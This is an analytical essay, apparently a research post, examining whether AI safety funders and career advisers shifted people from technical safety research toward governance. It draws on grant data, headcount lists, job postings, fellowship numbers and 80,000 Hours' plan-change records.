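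Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of technical training from a separate budget for building capacity across all catastrophic risks. Barnes did not count those grants, so technical safety received more than he found, and evaluations made up a smaller share of it.

### Why evaluations?

Most of the evaluation grants came from one call for proposals. Open Philanthropy opened it in November 2023, according to *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM Benchmarks and Forecasting*, and asked for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. At the time, Cotra was the only person focused mainly on technical grants. An open call brings in similar proposals that one person can compare fairly quickly, so a shortage of staff could explain why so much of the money went to a single topic, though not why Open Philanthropy chose that topic.

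Open Philanthropy said it wanted to build scientific understanding of what language models could soon do in the real world. A companion call invited other research on the same question, such as forecasts, because "the right approach to take to policy and safety" depended on the answer. That call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving's page on it.

These reasons concern informing people's decisions, and the grantmaker who replied to Barnes gave a similar one. Evaluations can show what a model can do and how fast its abilities are growing, and people who see this may put more effort into safeguards. Barnes worried that evaluations would help people understand very well when frightening systems arrive without stopping anyone from building them. So the theory of impact for the best-funded technical work was in dispute. A benchmark's results are easy to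 check, but whether a bad result leads to a safer decision depends on companies and governments, just as a policy report's impact does.

The benchmarks might also have done harm, because a good test of an AI agent helps anyone trying to improve it. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a benchmark that tests how well AI agents write software. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that the professor in charge was building such agents himself, as was at least one other grantee. Cotra wrote a post on whether the two calls would speed up AI, so the funder had at least considered the problem.

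Did Open Philanthropy prefer work with checkable results, or work that informs policy? Benchmarks have both features, so one has to look at work that has only one of them:

| | Others can soon check the results | Results are hard to check soon |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly informs decisions about AI | Capability benchmarks | Forecasts of AI's effects |
| Mainly tries to make AI safer | Robustness and interpretability experiments | Alignment theory |

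A funder that wanted checkable results would favour the left-hand column, and one that wanted to inform policy would favour the top row. Robustness and interpretability shared about $9 million with everything else in Barnes's count, which suggests that checkable results weren't enough to attract much funding. The companion call's $2 million suggests that informing policy wasn't enough either, though forecasts may cost less than benchmarks. One call supplied most of the money, so it's hard to be confident about either conclusion. Reviewers' scores would be much better evidence, especially if they showed robustness experiments losing to evaluations of similar quality.

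Like Open Philanthropy, the AI Safety Fund favoured evaluations. AI developers and philanthropies set up the fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. It chose one group of grantees from more than 100 proposals, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes tests of whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks or help cause large-scale harm. By then, AI companies and governments both wanted such tests. One commenter on Barnes's analysis saw this as a reason for philanthropists to fund something else, since the new AI safety institutes were already concentrating on evaluations.

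Open Philanthropy broadened its technical giving soon afterwards. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) set a high bar for conceptual research, new approaches to superintelligence, and more transparent model architectures. The first two are hard to check, which might partly explain the high bar. It can't be the whole reason, because work on architectures is mostly engineering and other researchers could test the result.

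The largest later grant was for work much less tangible than a benchmark. In 2026, $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation that had merged with Timaeus, a group that uses mathematical theory to study how neural networks learn. Timaeus got its first $143,000 in August 2023 from four people whom the funding platform Manifund had given money to distribute, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. The $160 million is more than eight times what Barnes found for evaluations in 2024. If Open Philanthropy did prefer evaluations, the preference didn't last, but a theorist looking for a grant in 2023 or 2024 may have had a better chance with the smaller funders.

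### Researchers and advocates

The best-known complaint about governance funding is that funders paid for too much research and too little advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe made it in his 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws, and wrote the series as CAIP was running out of money.

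Green-Lowe counted people working on US AI governance, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn. He classified them by job title:

- "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" meant a researcher
- "government relations associate", "communications director" or similar meant an advocate
- he divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did

He counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical alignment staff, and organisations that mainly recruit or raise funds. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI and the ten at CAIP, who he expected would soon need other jobs.

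This count is hard to check because Green-Lowe kept the list of names semi-private. Adding CAIP's ten staff as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Job titles matter more, because a policy analyst at a think tank may spend most of the week briefing congressional staff. If that were true of 50 of the people he counted as researchers, counting them as advocates would leave 152.5 researchers and 105.75 advocates, a ratio of 1.4. Green-Lowe thought researchers' part-time advocacy had a smaller effect. He assumed that researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective per hour as professional advocates, which still left almost three researchers per advocate.

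The count also doesn't show how many people applied for each kind of grant, and there may have been few good proposals for advocacy. Green-Lowe also had a strong interest in the answer, because funders had just turned down his organisation.

Still, if the ratio is roughly right, demands for impact don't easily explain it, because advocates can point to a shorter path to impact than researchers can. Green-Lowe ranked governance work by its distance from a change in AI companies' incentives. In his ranking, passing a law is the change itself, lobbying for the law is one step away, drafting it is two, commenting on someone else's draft is three, and general theorising is at least four. Each step depends on somebody else taking the next one. He thought most governance research was three or four steps away, and that it was unclear who was supposed to read it or what they would do differently as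 a result.

A funder that insisted on a clear causal chain to impact should have preferred lobbyists to researchers. Open Philanthropy's 2024 governance call instead invited research into legal frameworks, international agreements and "strategic analysis and threat modeling", work that is among the least directly connected to votes in Congress. Green-Lowe thought funders asked researchers too little about their impact, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint behind the idea that demands for impact pushed people toward policy.

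He also thought they asked in the wrong way. He had previously reviewed grants for homelessness services, where judges scored applications against published criteria, and he found nothing so formal in AI safety. One Long-Term Future Fund manager had suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 micro-dooms. When Green-Lowe asked about this later, the manager had come to think such estimates were too difficult and grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses. If that's typical, a well-argued theory of impact may have counted for less than the application forms imply.

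### Why advocates got less

Green-Lowe blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds. At the five main funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political experience. The five consisted of one clear expert, five borderline cases counted as half each, and ten people with a little experience counted as 15% each. The weights are arbitrary, but few of the grantmakers were former political professionals under any reasonable weighting. People may well find it easier to judge the kind of work they have done themselves, which would produce a preference for research even if no funder asked for a theory of impact.

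A simpler reason is US tax law. Ordinary charities, or 501(c)(3)s, can lobby only to a limited extent and can't take part in election campaigns. 501(c)(4)s can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct gifts to them. A donor in the top tax bracket might recover about a third of a gift to a think tank but nothing from the same gift to a lobbying group. Private foundations also face extra rules when they fund 501(c)(4)s, so many avoid funding them.

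Open Philanthropy judged CAIP, a policy group, by its impact and declined to fund it. In the rejection email, which Green-Lowe published, the funder praised CAIP's policy ideas but said its "counterfactual impact" didn't clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. It gave heightened sensitivities and worse tax treatment as reasons for the bar, and it doubted CAIP's political skills and lobbying record. CAIP was rejected despite results that were easy to count. Its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and had persuaded three offices to change draft bills.

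CAIP's failings make it a poor test of how funders treated advocacy in general. A former colleague of Green-Lowe's wrote that CAIP had hired too quickly and that two founding team members had left early. After talking to people who knew the funders, the colleague came to think these problems mattered more than they had first seemed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP and other advocacy groups, so not all funders opposed lobbying.

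Funders also feared a backlash. A clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress would be unlikely to revisit, while a weak research report would mostly waste money. As in Muehlhauser's calculation, a risk of harm can outweigh a better chance of success, so a funder who took impact seriously could choose the report even if the campaign was more likely to help and easier to explain.

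Donors' politics also affected what was funded. Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He thought this shouldn't change what people did, because other donors had millions of dollars available and there were too few promising projects. A commenter disagreed, arguing that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance would deter founders. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, at least for his team. If the commenter was even partly right, some policy projects went unfunded because of whom they hoped to work with, and a better theory of impact wouldn't have got them funded.

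### Money for advocacy since 2025

Open Philanthropy funded some lobbying. In August 2024 it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group in Washington. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a forum thread, describes large grants from Open Philanthropy to both the group's charity and its lobbying arm. Green-Lowe's former colleague guessed in 2025 that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year, but thought anything from 1% to 15% was plausible. Funders don't publish all their grants, and political grants are among the most likely to stay private.

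A 2026 appeal to donors counted three grants for policy work among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. The count relied on a search for the word "policy", and a commenter named five more grants that it had missed, each worth over $1 million, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. Adding these five makes governance funding look much larger, but all of them seem to have gone to ordinary charities, so they don't show any more money for lobbying.

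The governance call hadn't changed much by then. The version that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) closed in January 2026 offered money for research, training and general support in policy, law and related subjects, but didn't list lobbying. However, Coefficient Giving was adding people with political knowledge to its own staff. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the funder was hiring for US AI policy roles in Washington that summer.

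Most of the new political money seems to have come from elsewhere. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Individuals have also given to political action committees, which fund election campaigns. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, from the news site Transformer, reports that one donor attributed the gift to industry spending in Washington, including spending by a committee linked to OpenAI and the investment firm a16z. Donors responding to opponents' spending don't need applications that demonstrate impact. Safety groups still spent far less than the industry. By the 2026 appeal's count, the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000.

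### A preference for information

Benchmarks and policy research both produce information. Finding out what AI systems can do, or how a licensing law would work, fits Muehlhauser's 2020 answer to sign uncertainty and carries less political risk than a campaign. Open Philanthropy favoured evaluations on the technical side and research on the governance side, and a preference for information would explain this better than a preference for short causal chains. This is only a guess, since one call for proposals and US tax law could explain much of the pattern.

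A preference like this would favour think tanks over lobbying groups within governance, and benchmark builders over theorists within technical research, so it wouldn't favour governance as a whole. It could still have looked like a shift between the fields, because an interpretability researcher who couldn't find a grant in 2024 would have found more money in evaluations, which some people count as governance.

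## How many people worked in each field and who employed them

The estimate of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time-equivalent staff in 2025 comes from lists of organisations that one forum writer compiled that September. The writer found the organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites. The writer guessed staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Where only some of an organisation's staff worked on AI safety, the writer also guessed the fraction.

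The lists have 620 FTEs at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones, so non-technical work made up 44% of the total. (Another version has 604 and 500, which makes 45%.)

### What the growth curves measure

The compiler also plotted both fields back to 2010. Technical headcount fits an exponential curve, growing 21% a year and doubling in a little over three and a half years. Non-technical headcount fits a straight line, with about the same number of people joining each year, although growth sped up around 2023.

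These curves mostly show when organisations started, because the compiler assumed that each one had always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 technical safety staff in every year from 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015. The compiler agreed that the curve's figure for that year, about 50, was too high.

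Adding up the lists on the same assumption gives these totals:

| Year | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 110 | 114 | 51% |
| 2020 | 154 | 227 | 60% |
| 2022 | 406 | 294 | 42% |
| 2025 | 624 | 489 | 44% |

(The technical entries add up to four more than the published total.)

On these figures, governance's share peaked in 2020 and barely changed after ChatGPT. The early rows are hard to believe, since they show GovAI with 40 staff from 2018, and Miles Brundage thought in 2017 that policy was the more neglected field. But the last two rows matter, because the familiar claim that governance's share rose from a quarter to nearly half is based on comparing the 2025 lists with a separate count from 2022.

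### Was the growth really fivefold?

The same person made the 2022 count. It named 12 non-technical organisations and added 10 people elsewhere, for a total of 86, which the compiler rounded up to 100. Here is how that compares with 2025:

| Employer | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 organisations named in 2022 | 76 | 166 |
| Other organisations that had started by 2022 | 10 | 128 |
| Organisations dated 2023 or later | 0 | 195 |
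| Total | 86 | 489 |

Some of the apparent growth in the middle row may come from a wider definition. The row covers 13 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, that existed in 2022 but weren't on the earlier list. They probably had more than 10 staff between them at the time. If they already had all 128 staff, the 2022 total would have been 204, and the field would have grown 2.4-fold by 2025 instead of almost sixfold. The actual growth was presumably somewhere in between.

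Some of the growth in the top row is doubtful too. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, grew from 4 FTEs to 25, but someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of those 25 were relevant to risks from transformative AI, which would be about six people.

Other estimates for 2022 don't settle where governance started. That year, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, about two thirds of them on technical research. His 90% confidence interval ran from 100 people to 1,500. A revision in December raised the estimate to 400, three quarters of them technical, by combining three methods that disagreed badly about the split:

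| Method | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lists in AI Watch, a database of AI safety organisations | 196 | 151 | 44% |
| An older estimate, adapted, that allowed for academics | 580 | 100 | 15% |
| The 2022 count described above, adapted | 267 | 81 | 23% |

Governance's share was the same in 2022 as in 2025 by the AI Watch method, but it doubled or tripled over that period by the other two methods.

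The non-technical share probably did rise. Organisations dated 2023 or later would have raised it from 24% to 35% even if every older organisation had stayed as the 2022 count found it. But this calculation starts from the 86, so it fails if the 2022 count missed most of the governance field.

### The new employers

Of the 195 non-technical FTEs at newer organisations, 85 are at three government bodies: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK AI Security Institute and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

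These three government bodies account for roughly three quarters of the faster growth around 2023. Based on present staffing, organisations that started between 2018 and 2022 added an average of 36 non-technical FTEs a year. Those that started in 2023 and 2024 added 92 a year, or about 50 without the three bodies. The large government share is what one would expect if government demand was the main cause.

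Governments also wanted technical staff. The UK AI Security Institute has 50 FTEs on the technical list, twice as many as on the non-technical one. Across the whole field, newer organisations employ 39% of technical FTEs and 40% of non-technical ones.

Excluding the three government bodies, newer organisations employ 193 technical and 110 non-technical FTEs. If funders' demands for impact had strongly favoured governance, one might expect most of the new nonprofits to work on governance. However, some of the technical newcomers are companies that have investors and may never have needed a grant, such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability and has 29 FTEs.

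One organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appears to have moved from technical work to advocacy. Its technical entry, with 10 FTEs, ends in 2024, and its advocacy entry, with 5, begins the same year. This is about as close as the lists come to showing diversion, and it involves very few people. The lists can't show whether individuals at other organisations also moved from technical work to advocacy.

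Which field is larger depends on whether evaluations count as technical work or governance. The technical list includes 100 FTEs at three organisations labelled as working on evaluations: the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research. All three date from 2023. Counting these people as governance would make governance the larger field, with 589 FTEs to 520 in technical work.

### Who the count leaves out

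A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), in Berkeley, objected that the lists count only people at AI safety organisations, who are probably far fewer than the people working on AI safety. Many academics do relevant research without calling it AI safety, and the lists omit several Chinese groups. The technical list also gives CHAI 10 FTEs, but the researcher would have put 18.

The figures for AI companies are also incomplete. The technical list has 90 FTEs at four companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The compiler estimated these partly from published research, so people who do safety work only some of the time could easily be missing. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The non-technical list has 10 FTEs each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and none at other AI companies.

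The lists probably overcount governance staff at broad institutes and undercount staff at American policy groups. Jason Green-Lowe counted 258 full-time equivalents in US AI governance, excluding government employees. On a similar basis, the mainly American groups on the 2025 list have roughly 150. That list omits several groups already mentioned, such as the Center for a New American Security and Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it may be missing around 100 people.

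The number of governance academics is harder to estimate. More than 300 researchers on Google Scholar now list AI governance as an interest, up from 45 in 2022, but this is weak evidence of growth because anyone can add the tag to their profile. In 2022, eight of the 45 worked outside the organisations in the count. If the proportion is the same now, the count leaves out about 53 researchers.

Here is what each correction would do to the 2025 figures:

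| Correction | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | 489 | 44% |
| University groups are undercounted as badly as CHAI | 720 | 489 | 40% |
| AI companies have twice as many technical safety staff | 710 | 489 | 41% |
| Only a quarter of staff count at the Leverhulme Centre, Ada Lovelace and AI Now | 620 | 448 | 42% |
| Add 53 governance academics | 620 | 542 | 47% |
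| Add 100 staff at US policy groups | 620 | 589 | 49% |
| All five | 810 | 601 | 43% |

The corrections largely cancel out, but the real errors may not. The corrections also cover only 2025. The 2022 count missed the same kinds of people, and if it missed more of them in governance than in technical safety, governance's share rose less than it appears to have.

### What employers advertised for

Job advertisements are a useful check on headcounts because they show whom organisations wanted to hire. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that its job board published 1,820 vacancies in 2020, 4,317 in 2022 and 5,498 in 2024. These totals can't show a trend in AI governance because they cover everything the organisation considers important, including global health and animal welfare. Most of the increase also came before ChatGPT was released.

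The AI vacancies rose later, from an average of 63 a month in 2023 to 105 a month in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). That would raise AI's share of the board from about 15% to 23%, while the total number of vacancies grew by only 6%. Nonprofits posted the most AI jobs for most of this period, but companies and governments both briefly overtook them in early 2024.

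Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024. 80,000 Hours noted that this coincided with its decision to rank governance first, but it made that change in August 2024, about a year after the rise began, so the new ranking can't have started the rise. The 80,000 Hours job board also isn't independent of the organization's advice, because its staff choose which jobs to list. If they became keener on governance in 2023, they may have looked harder for policy jobs.

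*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) breaks down the board's AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026. Research was the most common skill, at 43% of postings, and policy came next at 24%. A posting could have more than one skill, and 414 had both of these, so "research" includes plenty of policy research. The mix varied a lot by employer:

| Employer | Postings | Asked for policy skills | Asked for research skills |
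|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 14% | 37% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 39% | 54% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 75% | 40% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 30% | 47% |
| Universities | 229 | 22% | 86% |

(The other 1,954 postings came from organisations that the analysis didn't sort, many of them small companies.)

Nonprofits, the employers most likely to depend on grants, asked for policy skills in 131 postings and for research skills without policy in 129. Some of those 129 may have been for forecasters or other non-technical researchers, but nonprofits appear to have been hiring for the two fields in similar numbers. If demands for impact did shift hiring toward governance, the shift was modest by this measure. There are no comparable figures from before 2023 to show whether the balance had changed.

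The postings also give some reason to doubt the headcounts. In the two counts, non-technical work accounts for 54% of all growth between 2022 and 2025, but only 24% of postings over roughly the same period asked for policy skills. The gap exists partly because governance organisations also need event managers and press officers, the board lists many information security jobs, and one posting may lead to several hires. But it would also appear if some of the apparent growth in governance came from counting more of the organisations that already existed.

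### Places on policy fellowships

Fellowships are one of the few routes into US policy with published numbers. Since 2022, more than 80 Horizon fellows have taken full-time placements in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon was preparing another 35 fellows for 2026, its largest group so far and more than twice the size of its first. It said the main limit on further growth was staff capacity, rather than money or the number of offices willing to take fellows.

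These fellows work on biotechnology as well as AI. Placements last up to two years (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026), so perhaps 50 or 60 people are on the programme at any one time. The 2025 count lists neither Horizon nor Congress, so it misses fellows in congressional offices.

In 2025 Horizon also started a part-time Career Accelerator, which offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to move into AI policy. It had taken on more than 60 participants by January 2026 and planned to expand to 100 to 150 a year. The program is too recent to have changed the 2025 headcount much.

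TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists in Congress, has grown much less. According to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026), it placed 15 fellows in January 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since 2015, an average of about 13 a year. Its fellows work on many subjects besides AI, and for 2027 it is concentrating on climate and energy, government services, and science policy.

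Horizon, the fellowship most closely tied to AI safety, grew quickly, while a general fellowship serving the same Congress hardly grew. If lawmakers' demand for technical advice were the only cause, we might expect both to have grown. The difference suggests that people who cared specifically about AI were paying for more places, though it doesn't show whether they did so because policy work was easy to justify. Horizon was also new, and new programmes often grow fast.

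Far more people still train for technical research than for policy. One estimate for 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships, while 15 to 20 governance fellowships will produce about 500 graduates. Many won't go on to full-time jobs in either field. But if most newcomers to AI safety had been turning toward policy, governance fellowships would probably be training a larger share of them.

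### Hiring at AI companies

AI companies can hire safety staff without a philanthropist's approval, so demands for impact could affect this large part of the field only indirectly, for instance through the advice applicants had received. The companies wanted mostly technical people. Of the 645 postings from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, 314 listed information security skills, 253 listed software engineering and 90 listed policy. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645 jobs. Security staff protect a company's models from theft, which not everyone would call technical AI safety, but few of them would count as governance staff either.

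By early 2025, 80,000 Hours had seen fewer safety-relevant job postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. This may reflect which jobs 80,000 Hours was willing to recommend as much as how many people each company hired.

Nobody seems to have published a full count of the field for 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published in March, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of the companies' staffing to guess that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Large airliners seat around 300 people. If the companies had 300 technical safety staff in 2025, instead of the 90 on the list, the technical total would rise to 830 and the non-technical share would fall from 44% to 37%.

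## What advisees and trainees went on to do

Unlike headcounts, records of individual careers can show where the people in a growing field came from. The organisations that advised or trained people kept some of these records, and those from 80,000 Hours are among the longest-running. In 2017, advice from 80,000 Hours sent far more people toward technical safety than toward policy. The policy recruits it described in 2018 came from law, government and philosophy, not from technical safety.

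### How 80,000 Hours rated a change of career

80,000 Hours counted plan changes, which its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) defines as cases where someone reported switching career paths because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff initially rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10, and later added ratings of 100 and 1,000.

In an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours (2019) explained that a rating depended on how likely the person was to have changed careers anyway and how much more good they would do in the new career than in the old one. A rating of 100 typically went to someone who had moved into a promising position in one of its "priority paths", such as AI strategy researcher at OpenAI. A rating of 10 often meant that someone had roughly a 10% chance of reaching such a position. Starting an entry-level policy job or a graduate degree aimed at AI safety could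 earn a 10.

The ratings are therefore circular as evidence that the advice was good. A move into AI policy scored highly partly because 80,000 Hours already recommended AI policy. If two lawyers each had a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, one in AI policy and the other in tax policy, the first might get a 10 and the second a 1. If 80,000 Hours then changed its mind about AI policy, the first lawyer's rating would fall even if their career stayed the same.

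80,000 Hours' first explicit list of priority paths, written in 2017, included AI policy and strategy. It based the list on a survey of community leaders, its own analysis of bottlenecks, and a judgment about where it could most easily help people enter. The last criterion favours careers with a clear entry route, whether or not anyone can explain how the work reduces risk.

Counting people is a better way to compare policy with technical safety than adding up ratings. But the counts still rely on people's accounts of their own decisions, which turned out to overstate 80,000 Hours' influence. Ajeya Cotra, who later ran Open Philanthropy's technical grants, contacted some of the people behind the most valuable changes in the 2018 review. When she asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise, some described a much smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed.

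According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on these changes by a factor of two. Of the 21 changes rated 100 or more that 80,000 Hours had recorded by the end of 2018, five failed its new standard. It had been especially over-optimistic about people with ties to effective altruism, who often had other help with changing careers. The figures for 2017 and 2018 probably exaggerate how much the advice mattered, in both technical safety and policy.

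### Technical safety led in 2017

In 2017, 80,000 Hours recorded 50 plan changes rated 10, up from 19 the year before. It focused most on technical safety, which it considered the most urgent area where it could help. By the end of the year, more than 15 people were in graduate school aiming to do technical safety research because of 80,000 Hours.

About five people had turned to AI policy or strategy. Two already worked in government and planned to work more on AI safety. The other three were at leading universities and had switched their focus to AI policy, and two of them had decided to pursue doctorates, in law and political science.

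An adviser that asked everyone to think about impact had sent about three people toward technical research for each one it sent toward policy. If demands for impact had favoured policy that year, one would expect the opposite.

More than half of the people who moved into technical safety had similar stories. They were in their early to mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and had come across effective altruism without getting involved. They found the 80,000 Hours material on AI safety "significantly more concrete in terms of next steps" than other resources, and applied for advice. An adviser helped them compare technical safety with their other options, suggested reading and introduced them to researchers.

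They were comparing 80,000 Hours with other sources of information, not technical careers with policy careers. A student can also have a clear next step, such as applying for a doctorate in machine learning, without being able to explain how the research would reduce risk. Still, it is hard to argue that technical safety lost these people because it was too vague.

The count partly reflects whom 80,000 Hours chose to help. It advertised its advice at the end of its article on AI risk and selected the applicants it thought most promising. In September 2017 it received 225 applications and advised 41 people. If staff preferred applicants who suited technical research that year, the count would be higher for technical research.

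The 2017 figures are also a poor test of the policy advice, because Brundage's policy guide came out in June 2017 and the counting year ended in November. On average, people first used the website about two years before making a plan change rated 10, so most people who reported a change that year had started reading long before the guide existed. The figures are more useful as a baseline from before 80,000 Hours promoted policy heavily.

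### The push into AI policy in 2018

80,000 Hours (2019) recorded 38 new plan changes rated 10 in 2018 and ten rated 100, which equalled the total rated 100 in all previous years. That year it also tested specialist advice on AI policy from Niel Bowerman, who advised 46 people, about a fifth of everyone it advised. Its first estimates of his advice ranged from about as effective as general advice to a fair bit more effective, but it said it was too early to tell.

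As part of the trial, Bowerman asked 134 people in the effective altruism community what was stopping them from going into AI policy. The most common answer was that they didn't know enough about the specific options, followed by a lack of credentials and money. They were apparently interested in policy but didn't know which jobs to take. A year earlier, people going into technical safety had praised the organisation's material for making the next steps clear.

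80,000 Hours also ran into difficult and controversial questions about how to present AI policy whenever it tried to write about it publicly. It later thought it might have been inefficient to invest so heavily in AI policy content before the field's pioneers had clearly framed the career path.

This is strong evidence that policy work was not easier to explain, at least up to 2018. The adviser with the most reason to explain it well was struggling to do so, and potential recruits reported the same problem. The survey would be more informative if Bowerman had also asked people interested in technical safety, who might have complained about a lack of concrete options too.

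Meanwhile, fewer people made large plan changes into technical research, because 80,000 Hours had raised its standard for recommending it. Early in 2018, some key people in AI safety told the organisation that candidates should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours used the top ten in its published advice, but remained unsure about that threshold. By then, some people it had advised in 2017 were following a recommendation that might no longer have applied to them. It found it reassuring that a graduate degree in machine learning was also good preparation for AI policy, among other careers.

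This could have diverted people from technical safety. For example, a student who started a machine-learning doctorate in 2017 to work on safety might have learned in 2018 that the bar was higher and gone into policy instead. An adviser would have contributed to that move because of doubts about whether the student was good enough, not because technical research had a weak theory of impact. If the doubts were justified, technical safety wouldn't have lost much.

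80,000 Hours doesn't report how many people did this. It had sent only a little over 15 people to graduate school for technical safety by the end of 2017, so the number from that group must be small. The same mechanism could have affected many more people later, as 80,000 Hours' audience grew.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours also learned that studying machine learning and working at an AI lab might be a good way into policy. On a CV, someone who followed that route would look like a technical researcher who had switched fields, even if they had planned to go into policy from the start.

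### The people in the examples

80,000 Hours described seven people in its 2018 review and the appendix. Five of them went into AI safety research or policy:

| Person | Earlier job or plan | Later work or study |
|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Corporate, environmental or prison law | AI policy research at GovAI |
| Michael Page | Law, as a way to earn money to donate | Policy adviser at OpenAI, then research fellow at CSET |
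| Carina Prunkl | Academic philosophy of physics | Research on the ethics and governance of AI at Oxford |
| Caleb W | Housing and transport policy for the New Zealand government | Master's degree in security studies, aiming at US policy |
| Zac Kenton | Academic theoretical physics | Machine-learning research at Oxford, aimed at technical AI safety |

(The other two were a doctor who moved into work on biological risks and a consultant who became a university administrator.)

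None of the seven left technical safety for policy. Cullen, Page and Prunkl had all planned careers outside AI safety, so they added to the field. Caleb W had already decided to work on existential risk but was unsure which direction to take, and spent most of the advice session on policy options outside New Zealand. Prunkl comes closest to someone technical safety might otherwise have recruited, since her doctorate was on the philosophy of quantum mechanics, but she had intended to stay in philosophy.

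Information and introductions seem to have mattered most in these cases. An adviser suggested AI policy to Cullen and introduced them to people in the field, which led to an internship and then a job offer. Page left his legal career because of an article about talent gaps, and estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought his move into direct work forward by two years. Caleb W estimated that there was a less than 50% chance he would have been on the same path without 80,000 Hours. None of the accounts describes anyone turning to policy because they couldn't explain the value of technical work.

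80,000 Hours chose these examples for a review that asked for donations, so they aren't a representative sample. Its ratings also made diversion from technical safety hard to see, because they measured how much more good someone would do in the new career than in the old one. If staff thought a researcher would do 100 units of good in technical safety and 110 in policy, moving to policy would gain only 10 units. A corporate lawyer who entered policy might gain nearly all 110, and so would make a much better example even if moves like the researcher's were just as common.

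The published cases are therefore good evidence that expansion happened, but weak evidence about how often diversion did. Finding diversion would require asking people who were already doing technical safety work, or were about to start, why they went into policy. 80,000 Hours saw technically skilled people choosing governance by 2024, apparently because they thought they could do more good there, but its report doesn't show whether a funder, an adviser or a new government job had led them to think so. Employers can also change direction, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did, leaving technical staff to decide whether to follow.

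### Later results from 80,000 Hours

After Cotra's criticism, 80,000 Hours replaced its points system with new measures, including the "criteria-based" plan change. The 2022 version required someone to have taken a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours.

In its review of 2020, 80,000 Hours reported 188 criteria-based plan changes and a net gain of 11 "top" ones. It also thought it had produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. So its influence on careers didn't grow in the first two years after it put policy at the top of its list. Its main guess for the decline was that rapid audience growth before 2017 had given it a one-off boost. Moves into policy may still have grown as a share of all plan changes, but the headline figures cover every problem the organisation worked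 on. For 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) summarised its progress mainly by how much people used its services, reporting, for example, that podcast listening time had doubled.

In a 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. The organisation counted 266 of these responses as criteria-based plan changes and considered 19 the most impressive cases of its influence. These again came from all problem areas. 80,000 Hours also reported a single figure for "AI safety and AI policy", which 59% of respondents thought were among the most pressing problems.

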